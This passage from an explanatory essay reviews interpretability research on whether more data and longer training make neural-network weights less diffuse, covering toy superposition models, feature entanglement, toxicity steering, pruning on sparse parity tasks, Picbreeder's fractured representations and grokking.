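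Memorising more examples requires larger weights. When 30 examples are represented as the corners of a regular polygon, neighbouring directions are 12 degrees apart, so directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.978. A bias that cancels the false signal from a neighbour therefore also reduces the correct output from 1 to 0.022. Because the output grows with the square of the length, making the directions 6.8 times as long restores it to 1. For five examples, represented as a pentagon, a factor of 1.2 is enough. In the experiment, the weights were largest at around 30 examples and shrank again for larger sets.

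On large training sets, the network stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. On medium-sized training sets, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern. As the training set grew through this range, the error on unseen inputs rose and then fell, which is called double descent.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages at different sizes:

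| | Original experiment | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Clean storage of examples ends at about | 700 examples | 100 examples |
| Storage of general features begins at about | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |

Neither Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference in sizes. The exact sizes therefore mean little, but the order of the stages seems robust. Hobbhahn also found double descent with a tenth as many features and with a ReLU on the hidden layer.

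### How much data is enough

Henighan and colleagues suggested two reasons for the switch from examples to features. The large weights needed for memorising might incur too large a penalty from weight decay. Or each feature might have to appear several times in different combinations before training can separate it from the others, as with French and recipes in the small network.

Jermyn tested both ideas. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change when the switch happened. When he changed how often features were active, the switch happened once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. A feature active in one example out of a thousand reaches ten appearances after about 10,000 examples, while one active in one out of a million needs about ten million. The rule fitted less well in networks with more hidden dimensions, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

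These results support part of noosphr's claim. Training on too few examples gives weights that make no sense feature by feature, and adding enough examples fixes this. More data changed what the network packed into the layer, but even with plenty of data it packed five features into two dimensions, so each hidden unit still helps represent several features. Adding data gradually might even make the weights harder to read at first, because they are messiest at the intermediate stage.

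One network can also store both individual examples and general features. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored that example alongside four general features and dropped the fifth feature. Text from the web contains many copies of some passages, such as software licences, so something similar may happen in language models. The experiment doesn't test this, and Henighan and colleagues left open whether their account of memorisation applies to real models.

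### More data for one feature

A training set can be large overall and still have too little of one kind of data. To study this case, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, defined the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has an entanglement of 0, and one on the same line as another has an entanglement of 1. Opposite directions also count as fully entangled, although a ReLU can keep two opposite features apart if they never occur together. The researchers used the absolute value because one could describe either of two opposite features by its antonym, which would point the same way as the other feature.

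They trained small four-layer transformers on sequences from three sources. Each source repeats the same four symbols in its own fixed order. For example, one might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D. To predict the next symbol, a network has to know the source and the last symbol. There are 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, and each counts as a feature. The residual stream had only four dimensions, so the 12 features had to overlap. Their average entanglement could be no lower than 0.43, the Welch bound.

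The researchers then cut the data from one source by different amounts and trained ten networks on each mixture. When the source was rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other sources. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply, but only to about the level of the other features, around 0.8.

An overlap of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees between two directions, while the lowest possible average overlap corresponds to 65 degrees. Balancing the data made the rare features overlap no more than the others, but all of them were still much closer together than they had to be.

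The experiment also varied the source's share of the data, so it doesn't show whether doubling the data from every source, which would leave the shares unchanged, would reduce entanglement. The share could matter because, in a layer of fixed width, one feature may become more separate at the expense of others. Suppose three features lie in a plane with 60 degrees between their lines, so that each has an entanglement of 0.5. If one moves to within 10 degrees of a right angle to both of the others, its entanglement falls to 0.17. The other two are then 20 degrees apart, and their entanglement rises to 0.94.

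### Toxic text in a language model

Li and colleagues then applied the idea to toxicity, a feature that developers make rare by filtering training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with 24 layers, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25% of the training data, which totaled 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

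To measure how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect toxic text from the activations of a single attention head. Probes on the model with 25% toxic data were more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). More heads also allowed very accurate probes, so the change in some heads was larger than the average. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to the direction of the best probe. About 11 were toxic words in the model with toxic data, compared with about six in the clean model.

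If toxicity has a more separate direction, it should also be easier to suppress. The researchers shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model generated text, and scored the text's toxicity from 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary text, which rises if the shift disturbs other things the model does.

| Training data | Shift | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
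|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The weak shift raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but it reduced toxicity by 33 points in the model with toxic data and by only 5 points in the clean one. With more than 10% toxic data, the benefit shrank. The strong shift raised the loss by 0.61 in the model with toxic data, more than twice the increase in the clean model. So even after training on plenty of toxic text, the model's toxicity directions overlap with what it needs for ordinary text.

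The language-model results are also less direct than those from the small transformers. Li and colleagues could not compare entanglement in Olmo-1B with its theoretical minimum, because nobody knows how many features such a model has. A probe's accuracy measures how well it separates toxic from harmless text, not how much toxicity overlaps with other features.

All of these measurements are also of activations, and separate directions in the activations don't imply separate weights. In the rotated eight-weight network from the beginning, the two features have an entanglement of zero even though both use every hidden unit. So the experiment is good evidence that more data can make a rare concept easier to find and control, but weak evidence about how many weights carry it.

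### Skills that share neurons despite unlimited data

If noosphr is right, diffuse weights should be rare when the data follow a short, exact rule and never run out. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on such a task, compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input is a few control bits followed by task bits. The control bits select which task bits count. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

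In a small version with two control bits and four task bits, the first control bit could select the first two task bits and the second control bit the last two:

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1101 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1101 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1101 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

When both control bits are on, the answer depends on all four task bits. One can find it by solving the two simple tasks and checking whether exactly one of their answers is 1. Here the answers are 0 and 1, so the combined answer is 1.

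The researchers used six control bits and 18 task bits, three for each control bit. The networks learned two families of tasks. One family consisted of the first three simple tasks and their combination, and the other consisted of the last three and their combination. The families use different task bits, and no input involves both families. With 2¹⁸ settings of the task bits and eight tasks, there are about 2.1 million possible inputs. A program can generate as many as needed for training, and the researchers trained the networks until they converged.

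An engineer could build this network as two separate halves, one per family, but the trained networks looked quite different. The researchers drew the connections of one with two hidden layers and found them dense, without obvious structure. They also removed neurons one at a time and measured how much the error on each task changed. Some neurons mattered a great deal for tasks in both families.

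To test how far the families depended on the same neurons, Michaud and colleagues tried to keep one combined task and delete the other. They removed the neurons that mattered least for the first task, then trained the remaining network on that task for 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery had to come from what survived the pruning. They removed as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first task. Often, they could also recover part of the other task, so pruning for one family had not removed the other.

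The result varied a lot between networks trained on the same data with the same rule but from different random starting weights. In some, the families were separate enough that pruning for one did delete the other. This variation seems to come from chance at the start of training, as with the neuron that dogs and airplanes shared. Sharing may do no harm here either, because no input involves both families.

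Part of the overlap may come from the pruning method. Michaud and colleagues removed neurons in order of their individual effect, and they say a better method might separate the skills more cleanly. They also don't claim that the task resembles most real data.

They also changed the training rule by adding a penalty called the group lasso:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

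Each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, along with its bias. Unlike weight decay, this penalty is lower for one neuron than for the same neuron split into several copies. The penalty is √8, or about 2.8, for the earlier neuron with weights of 2, and 4 × √2, or about 5.7, for the four copies with weights of 1.

After 10,000 more steps with this penalty, the connections were sparse and the researchers could remove more neurons without losing the first combined task. They could no longer recover the other combined task at any level of pruning, but they had trained on the first alone during those steps, so the network lost one skill while it became sparser. The result shows that the remaining skill didn't need the diffuse connections, but not that a network would keep both skills and give each its own neurons.

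### Python without Python neurons

Michaud and colleagues looked for a similar separation in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, by trying to keep its ability to predict Python code while removing other parts. In one comparison, they pruned half of the MLP neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, then retrained the model on Python. The loss returned to its original level of about 1.300 when they pruned the components that seemed least important for Python, and reached 1.301 after the same amount of retraining when they pruned components at random.

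Choosing carefully what to prune worked better than random pruning before retraining, but the two tied afterward. The researchers concluded that the model doesn't seem to divide its neurons into a Python set and a non-Python set, at least not one their method can detect. The method used gradients to estimate the importance of each component. For neurons, these estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effect of removing the component (both on a logarithmic scale), but for dimensions of the residual stream the correlation was only 0.05. The tie may therefore come partly from poor estimates. Retraining can also hide differences, because it lets a model rebuild what it has lost.

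### Coverage can matter more than amount

The parity task also shows that more data of one kind can't always make up for missing data of another. In a harder version, each of four control bits selects four of 64 task bits, and the combined task uses all four sets, so it depends on 16 bits. Within two billion samples, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task when the training data also included the four simple tasks, but none of 40 learned it when the data contained only the combined task.

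Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks solve the simple tasks in their first hidden layer and combine the answers in the next. If so, the weights for a simple task are used for both that task and the combined one. Broad data can therefore increase the number of tasks that depend on a weight, because the network learns parts it can reuse. Sharing weights between related tasks does not make them hard to read in the way that sharing between unrelated tasks does, just as a program can call the same routine from many places and still be readable.

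### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks with practically identical outputs, one of which was never trained on data. That network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image comes from a network that takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour. The site showed a user 15 images, the user picked favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made altered copies of the networks that drew them. NEAT starts with small networks and changes both their weights and their wiring. Over many generations, users bred thousands of images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

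The researchers converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The training image had 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, and the second network was trained on all of them at each of 100,000 steps, so the training data covered the whole image at this resolution.

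The two skulls look the same, but the networks compute them differently. Each network's input is a position, so the activations of any neuron across all positions also form an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some later neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, the images are irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only in the output layer, after 12 layers.

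The most direct of the four experiments on what weights do was to change single weights and watch the output. In the evolved skull network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the image in ways that didn't correspond to any part of the pictured object.

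Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several disconnected places. "Entangled" means that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it. Entanglement in this sense is multiple use, which is different from the overlap between directions that Li and colleagues measured.

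A simple function shows why complete data don't prevent fracture. The distance of a point from the centre line, $|x|$, is the same on the left and on the right. A network can compute it in two ways:

$$y = 1 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = 1 \cdot |x|$$

The left-hand version has one unit for each side of zero, and the right-hand version has a single symmetric unit. Both give 2 for $x = -2$ and $x = 2$. Raising the first weight in each from 1 to 1.5 breaks the symmetry of the two-unit version, which then gives 2 on the left and 3 on the right, while the one-unit version gives 3 on both sides. As with the split neuron, more data can't make either version fit better than the other, because before the change they agree for every $x$.

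### How far the skull comparison goes

The researchers tested whether the trained network was well organised along different axes, as the rotated eight-weight network is. They redrew the activations along new axes and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. They also tested whether the disorganisation came from the Picbreeder networks' unusual units, such as sines and bell curves, but networks with only ReLU units were just as disorganised after training. The butterfly and the apple gave similar results.

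However, the evidence is largely visual. Kumar and colleagues judged organisation by looking at the images and chose which weight changes to print. They did try to show both networks at their best, and they also published the complete set.

A single image is also a narrow test. A network that only ever draws one skull can learn the pixels on each side separately, without representing the symmetry of skulls. Training on thousands of different skulls might favour a shared, symmetric mechanism, because learning each side separately would then take far more work. The researchers raise this possibility but leave the experiment to others. They think more skulls might unify the network, or might only lower its error while it remains fractured.

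People also chose the evolved images, and people tend to like symmetry. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later generations inherited a symmetric design. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents, rather than people, chose the images. A skull they evolved changed smoothly when its network was altered, and was less fractured than a skull trained by gradient descent. The effect therefore doesn't require human users, but taste may still matter, because agents that have learned from human images may prefer symmetry too.

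The fixed goal may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder images, without users to guide the search. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. For this reason, they limit their claim that gradient descent produces fractured networks to what they call conventional training, in which a network with a fixed architecture learns a single target.

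The evolved network also had different wiring, with far fewer connections than the trained one. Gradient descent on that wiring failed to reproduce the skull from any of three random starts. The two networks being compared therefore differ in wiring, order of learning and search method. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to such image tasks, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

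*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) kept gradient descent but changed the training objective. A second network learned to compress the activation patterns of the network that draws the image, and the drawing network was trained both to match the target and to keep those patterns easy to compress. On the butterfly, its internal images became much more regular, while its output stayed nearly identical to that of a network trained in the usual way. The comparison of images is again qualitative, and two of the researchers had also worked on the original skull study. But both networks were trained on the same pixels, so the difference came from the objective. For this image, at least, a shortage of data did not cause the usual network's irregularity.

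### Where data remain thin

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where data are scarce, although the skull network had all of its data. With many examples of every kind, a network can give correct answers even if it handles each kind separately. With few examples, it has to apply a principle it learned elsewhere, which it can't do if that principle works only in particular contexts.

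They illustrate this with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three tries but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have learned one general way of adding, or it may have seen enough examples to learn several separate ways that together cover these cases. Correct answers alone can't distinguish between the two, just as the picture of the skull doesn't show how the network produces it.

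However large a collection of text becomes, it contains few examples of some words and facts, because their frequencies have a long tail. A few words, such as "the", are extremely common, and a vast number are very rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the word at rank $r$ is about $1/r$ times as common as the most common word. Facts have a similar tail. Many texts mention the capital of France, while perhaps only one mentions the year a certain village built its bridge.

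Suppose that each sentence in a collection states one fact from a list of a million, and that the frequencies of the facts follow Zipf's law. The most common fact then takes up about 7% of the sentences. The fact at rank $r$ appears, on average, about

$$0.07 \times \frac{N}{r}$$

times in a collection of $N$ sentences. This gives the following numbers of facts:

| Sentences | Facts with at least 10 expected appearances | Facts with between 1 and 10 |
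|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7,000 | 63,000 |
| 10 million | 69,000 | 625,000 |

The larger collection contains ten times as many well-covered facts, but also ten times as many that appear only a few times. With about 144 million sentences, every fact on the list would appear ten times. But a real list of facts has no end, because a larger collection also mentions more people, villages and bridges.

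About ten appearances were enough in Jermyn's toy networks. The number for language models may be very different, but the argument works for any fixed number. Michaud and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks learned many parity tasks whose frequencies followed a law of this kind. The networks learned the common tasks first and the rare ones later, and the researchers behind that work conjectured that language models learn in a similar way. At any point in training, such a model would have learned some things thoroughly and others hardly at all.

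noosphr's condition of ample data can therefore hold for some of what a language model learns, but not for all of it. The feature "in French" appears in so many texts that its data stopped being scarce long ago. A fact that appears on only one web page is just as scarce in a collection of a trillion words as in a small one.

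## Grokking, when longer training replaces memorised answers with a rule

noosphr's evidence is that a network can memorise its training examples first and learn the rule behind them much later. If the weights become compact and easy to read at that point, diffuseness may be a symptom of memorising, which enough data and training would remove.

### Filling in tables

The experiments mostly use modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. For example, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of such operations, most of them modulo 97. The table for addition has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the networks, so they couldn't use its digits or size. The researchers trained each network on a random share of the entries and tested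 it on the rest.

In the best-known run, the network was trained on half of the entries in a division table. It answered nearly all the training entries correctly within 1,000 steps. It did little better than guessing on unseen entries until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

The delay grows quickly as the training data shrink. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, reducing the share of entries used for training by one percentage point, within the range of 25% to 30%, raised the median time to learn the rule by 40 to 50%. At that rate, learning the rule from 25% of the entries takes five to eight times as long as from 30%. With much larger shares, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more closely together.

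With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to the training method. But grokking doesn't require weight decay, since the million-step run used none.

The networks did not always learn the rule behind the data, even when it was short. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorised, even when they trained on 95% of the table. They did generalise on a table that mixes two rules, division when $y$ is odd and subtraction when it is even.

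Power and colleagues plotted the weights of the output layer. In some networks trained on addition, the numbers lay around a circle. This suggests that these networks had found some structure, but the plot doesn't measure how many weights carry the rule.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle is for. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

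The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and the frequency $k$ is how many times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ runs through all 113 numbers. The embedding stores the angle as two activations, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the attention and MLP layers then combine these values using two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
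$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output layer gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is highest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 113.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with $k = 1$. One step around the circle is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. The cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identities give

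$$\cos(w(3+5)) = (-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) = 0.62$$
$$\sin(w(3+5)) = (0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) = 0.78$$

which is the point at 51.4 degrees, one step from the start. The scores are therefore:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The score peaks at 1, the correct answer, and the network never has to subtract 7.

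With 113 numbers, a single frequency gives too many wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, and four others trained the same way from different random starts used three or four each.

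To check this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing all the others reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence that they found the rule the network uses, and few experiments on trained networks explain a network as completely.

### The rule forms before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies they had found to track the rule during training with two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. A rising excluded loss means the network increasingly relies on the rule for pairs it has already memorised.

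For the first 1,400 passes over the training data, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was memorising without the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its accuracy hardly changed on either training or unseen pairs, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which shows that the network was coming to rely more on the rule. On unseen pairs, the remaining memorisation still outweighed the rule.

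Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The weights also became more concentrated in a few frequencies, fastest in this last stage. The jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change in the weights.

### Where neurons and inputs drop out

On some tasks, the weights also become sparser in the ordinary sense. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Google's PAIR group on strings of thirty digits. As the network learned the rule, its weights on the 27 irrelevant digits fell almost to zero, which is the clearest example of what noosphr describes.

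The training rule helped produce that picture. Pearce and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the weights, which favours zeros. They note that the more common penalty, on the squares of the weights, led to redundant neurons on this task.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied a similar task with 40 digits, only three of which affect the answer. Their network had 1,000 neurons and trained on 1,000 examples, with weight decay but no penalty on the weights' absolute values. To find the neurons that mattered, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as every prediction stayed the same.

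While the network was memorising, its predictions depended on a large share of its neurons. After it had learned the rule, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. Three binary digits have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons would allow one for each combination. A solution with four neurons also exists, but training didn't produce it.

The neurons in the small group were barely active during memorisation. Shortly before the jump in accuracy, their weights began to grow rapidly, while most other neurons' weights shrank towards zero. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that replaces it. Weight decay removes the weaker subnetwork, as it removed the weaker route in the earlier layered network.

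Here longer training made a function depend on far fewer neurons, without any new data. This refutes a simple version of the opposing view, that gradient descent never favours concentrating a function in fewer neurons.

Weights can carry part of a rule while they are dense, so the word "memorising" oversimplifies the dense stage. Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers on addition and division tables. Before the jump, the network trained on addition correctly answered about as many unseen entries as it could get by swapping $a$ and $b$ and recalling the answer. It seems to have learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add.

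### Why the rule wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by the size of the weights each solution needs. Training lowers the loss by raising the network's score for the correct answer. Larger weights give higher scores, but weight decay penalises large weights. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same scores with smaller weights. On this account, grokking happens when the rule is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn, so the network memorises first and then shifts to the rule.

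Each extra example increases the weight decay penalty for memorising but not for the rule, which already covers it. Suppose the penalty for memorising is 2 units per example and the penalty for the rule is 1,000 units however many examples there are. Memorising has the smaller penalty with 100 examples, at 200 units, but the larger one with 2,000 examples, at 4,000 units. The two penalties are equal at 500 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at 500 examples. The theory therefore predicts that the strength of weight decay affects how fast a network switches from memorising to the rule, but not how much data it needs to do so.

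They tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that used the rule did not.

The researchers also correctly predicted a more surprising effect, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the rest of the table fell from 100% to nearly zero. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried.

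Near the critical training-set size, the two circuits can also coexist. In at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, accuracy settled at a middling level, 83% in one case.

The theory can't explain why grokking also happens without weight decay, as in the million-step run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, but didn't test this.

Efficiency in this sense also depends on the total size of the weights, not on how many of them a circuit uses, as the earlier example of copying a neuron showed. The theory can therefore explain why the memorised answers disappear, but it doesn't predict that the rule will end up in one place.

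### Compact in frequencies, spread over weights

The network that adds modulo 113 is a good test of whether learning a rule makes weights less diffuse, because Nanda and colleagues explained almost all of how it works. The network can be described very briefly in terms of frequencies, but its weights are less simple.

In the example with seven numbers, the cosine wave has these values for the numbers 0 to 6:

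$$1,\; 0.62,\; -0.22,\; -0.90,\; -0.90,\; -0.22,\; 0.62$$

The wave can be described by frequency with a single number, an amplitude of 1 at frequency 1, but writing it as embedding weights takes seven non-zero numbers. A wave over 113 numbers needs 113 non-zero weights, even if it occupies only one of the embedding's 128 dimensions. If it runs through all of them, it involves 113 × 128 = 14,464 weights, which the other waves also use.

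The MLP neurons are more orderly. For 433 of the 512, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in their activations. But each frequency is still spread across many neurons, 87 on average and 44 for frequency 14. No single neuron or weight represents a sum such as 3 + 5.

So the learned rule greatly reduces multiple use in the neurons, if we count each frequency as one function, but the weights remain dense and each frequency remains non-local. As with the rotated eight-weight network, the compactness appears only after a change of basis, and here one has to know to look for waves.

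Addition doesn't need all of this spread. Pearce and colleagues placed the numbers on a circle for a small network, which then learned to add modulo 67 perfectly with five neurons and 20 weights. A network they trained from scratch, which had 24 neurons and 3,216 weights, learned the same rule but spread it more widely, using four frequencies.

Pushing a network to be sparse can prevent it from learning the rule. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the weights' absolute values, none of their networks grokked, although many did with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They speculate that this kind of addition requires computation spread over many neurons, which a penalty that favours zeros discourages.

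They tried only three strengths of that penalty, so a weaker one might still have worked. But the contrast with the strings of digits makes sense. The rule for those strings depends on only three inputs, so its natural form has many zeros, while addition on a circle uses every number.

A network can also learn the rule and remain diffuse when described by frequency. Networks trained with dropout, which switched off a fifth of their neurons at a time, answered at least about 99.6% of all pairs correctly. But they used eight or nine frequencies, and their embeddings were not concentrated in those frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout makes redundancy useful, though these networks may also have needed more training.

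### Data, training steps and weight decay

noosphr's claim combines several causes that the experiments can partly separate. Varying the share of the table for addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues found three outcomes:

| Share of pairs in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | Memorises, with no rule after 40,000 passes |
| 30% to 50% | Memorises, then learns the rule |
| 60% or more | Learns the rule at once |

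Ample data prevents the memorising stage instead of ending it. When a network was trained on sums of five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step, its accuracy on seen and unseen sums rose together. With only 700 examples, accuracy on unseen sums rose later. Grokking is a sign that data are limited but sufficient to learn the rule, and the shortage of data made these networks memorise.

Beyond that point, adding training data had less effect. Every network that was trained with weight decay and learned to add used some version of the same waves, whatever share of the data it trained on. More data may have made the frequencies a little more concentrated. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate. For the output weights, it was 0.77 to 0.79 in networks trained on 40% and 50% of the data, and 0.80 to 0.91 in those trained on more.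 But there was only one network for each share, and the embeddings showed no clear trend.

Longer training helps a network learn the rule only if it has enough data. A network with too few pairs can train for a very long time without learning the rule, and further training can even destroy a rule the network has already learned, which is called ungrokking.

The role of weight decay is less clear. In the experiments on addition modulo 113, networks without regularisation (a pressure against complicated solutions) didn't grok, and weaker weight decay made grokking slower. On addition modulo 53, networks memorised the answers at the usual weight decay and learned the rule only when it was five times as strong. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay penalises memorising so small a table only lightly, so it has to be stronger before networks learn the rule. That doesn't fit easily with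 the theory of Varma and colleagues, in which the strength of weight decay affects only how fast networks grok, though the networks with weaker decay may have needed more time.

Extra compute can also be used to train a larger network, but this had the opposite effect from the one noosphr's claim suggests. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on half of the division table. The smallest failed to learn. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule at once, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the data. The largest memorised first and grokked later, because increasing a network's size speeds up memorising more than it speeds up learning the rule.

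This stage became rare when the table was large enough. For the tables modulo 197 and 199, at least one of the ten runs at each network size showed no delay. Song and Ye measured learning times rather than the structure of the weights, but their results count against the idea that networks memorise because they are too small.

### One rule or many

famouswaffles objected that these networks learned tables, not language. Grokking itself isn't limited to tables. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic data. They explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. But a delay on a language task doesn't imply that a short rule lies behind it.

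The arithmetic tasks are unusual in that one circuit memorises the answers, another computes them, and there is little in between. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to need many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which differ in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Some may be general, and others may apply to a few hundred words. Many facts, such as the name of a village's founder, follow no rule and have to be memorised however long training lasts.

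The table that mixes division and subtraction is a small step towards noosphr's "soup of disjoint rules". The networks learned it, so they can learn data that contains more than one rule. However, Power and colleagues did not examine how the network worked internally, and a table with two exact rules is still very different from English.

Scale is also a practical obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on one task, and their measures depend on knowing the frequencies. Nobody can yet search a language model this way for all the compact rules it might contain.

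### Models that read most of their text once

Networks in grokking experiments train on the same examples thousands of times. A large language model trains on most of its text about once, more like the network that received new five-digit sums at every step. One might therefore expect language models to show no delay, and no moment at which a rule replaces memorised answers.

Some researchers use "grokking" for a shift from memorising to generalising that depends on the amount of data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. They estimate that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. For a billion weights that is 450 megabytes, far less than the text such models usually train on. When the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of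 it and generalised more. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also reports a dataset size beyond which models gradually shift towards generalising.

These results support noosphr's view of the role of data. But they concern what a model stores, not how widely it is spread across the weights, and a general rule could be spread over as many weights as the memorised text was.

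Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a delay between memorisation and generalisation during the training of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights that was trained in roughly one pass over its data. They compared the model at ten stages of training. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low, and measured generalisation by the model's score on standard tests after brief extra training.

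The model memorised different groups of text at different times, and its scores on related test questions rose after a delay. The delay was longer for text memorised later. The model had to memorise more text before its scores improved on maths and code than on common-sense questions.

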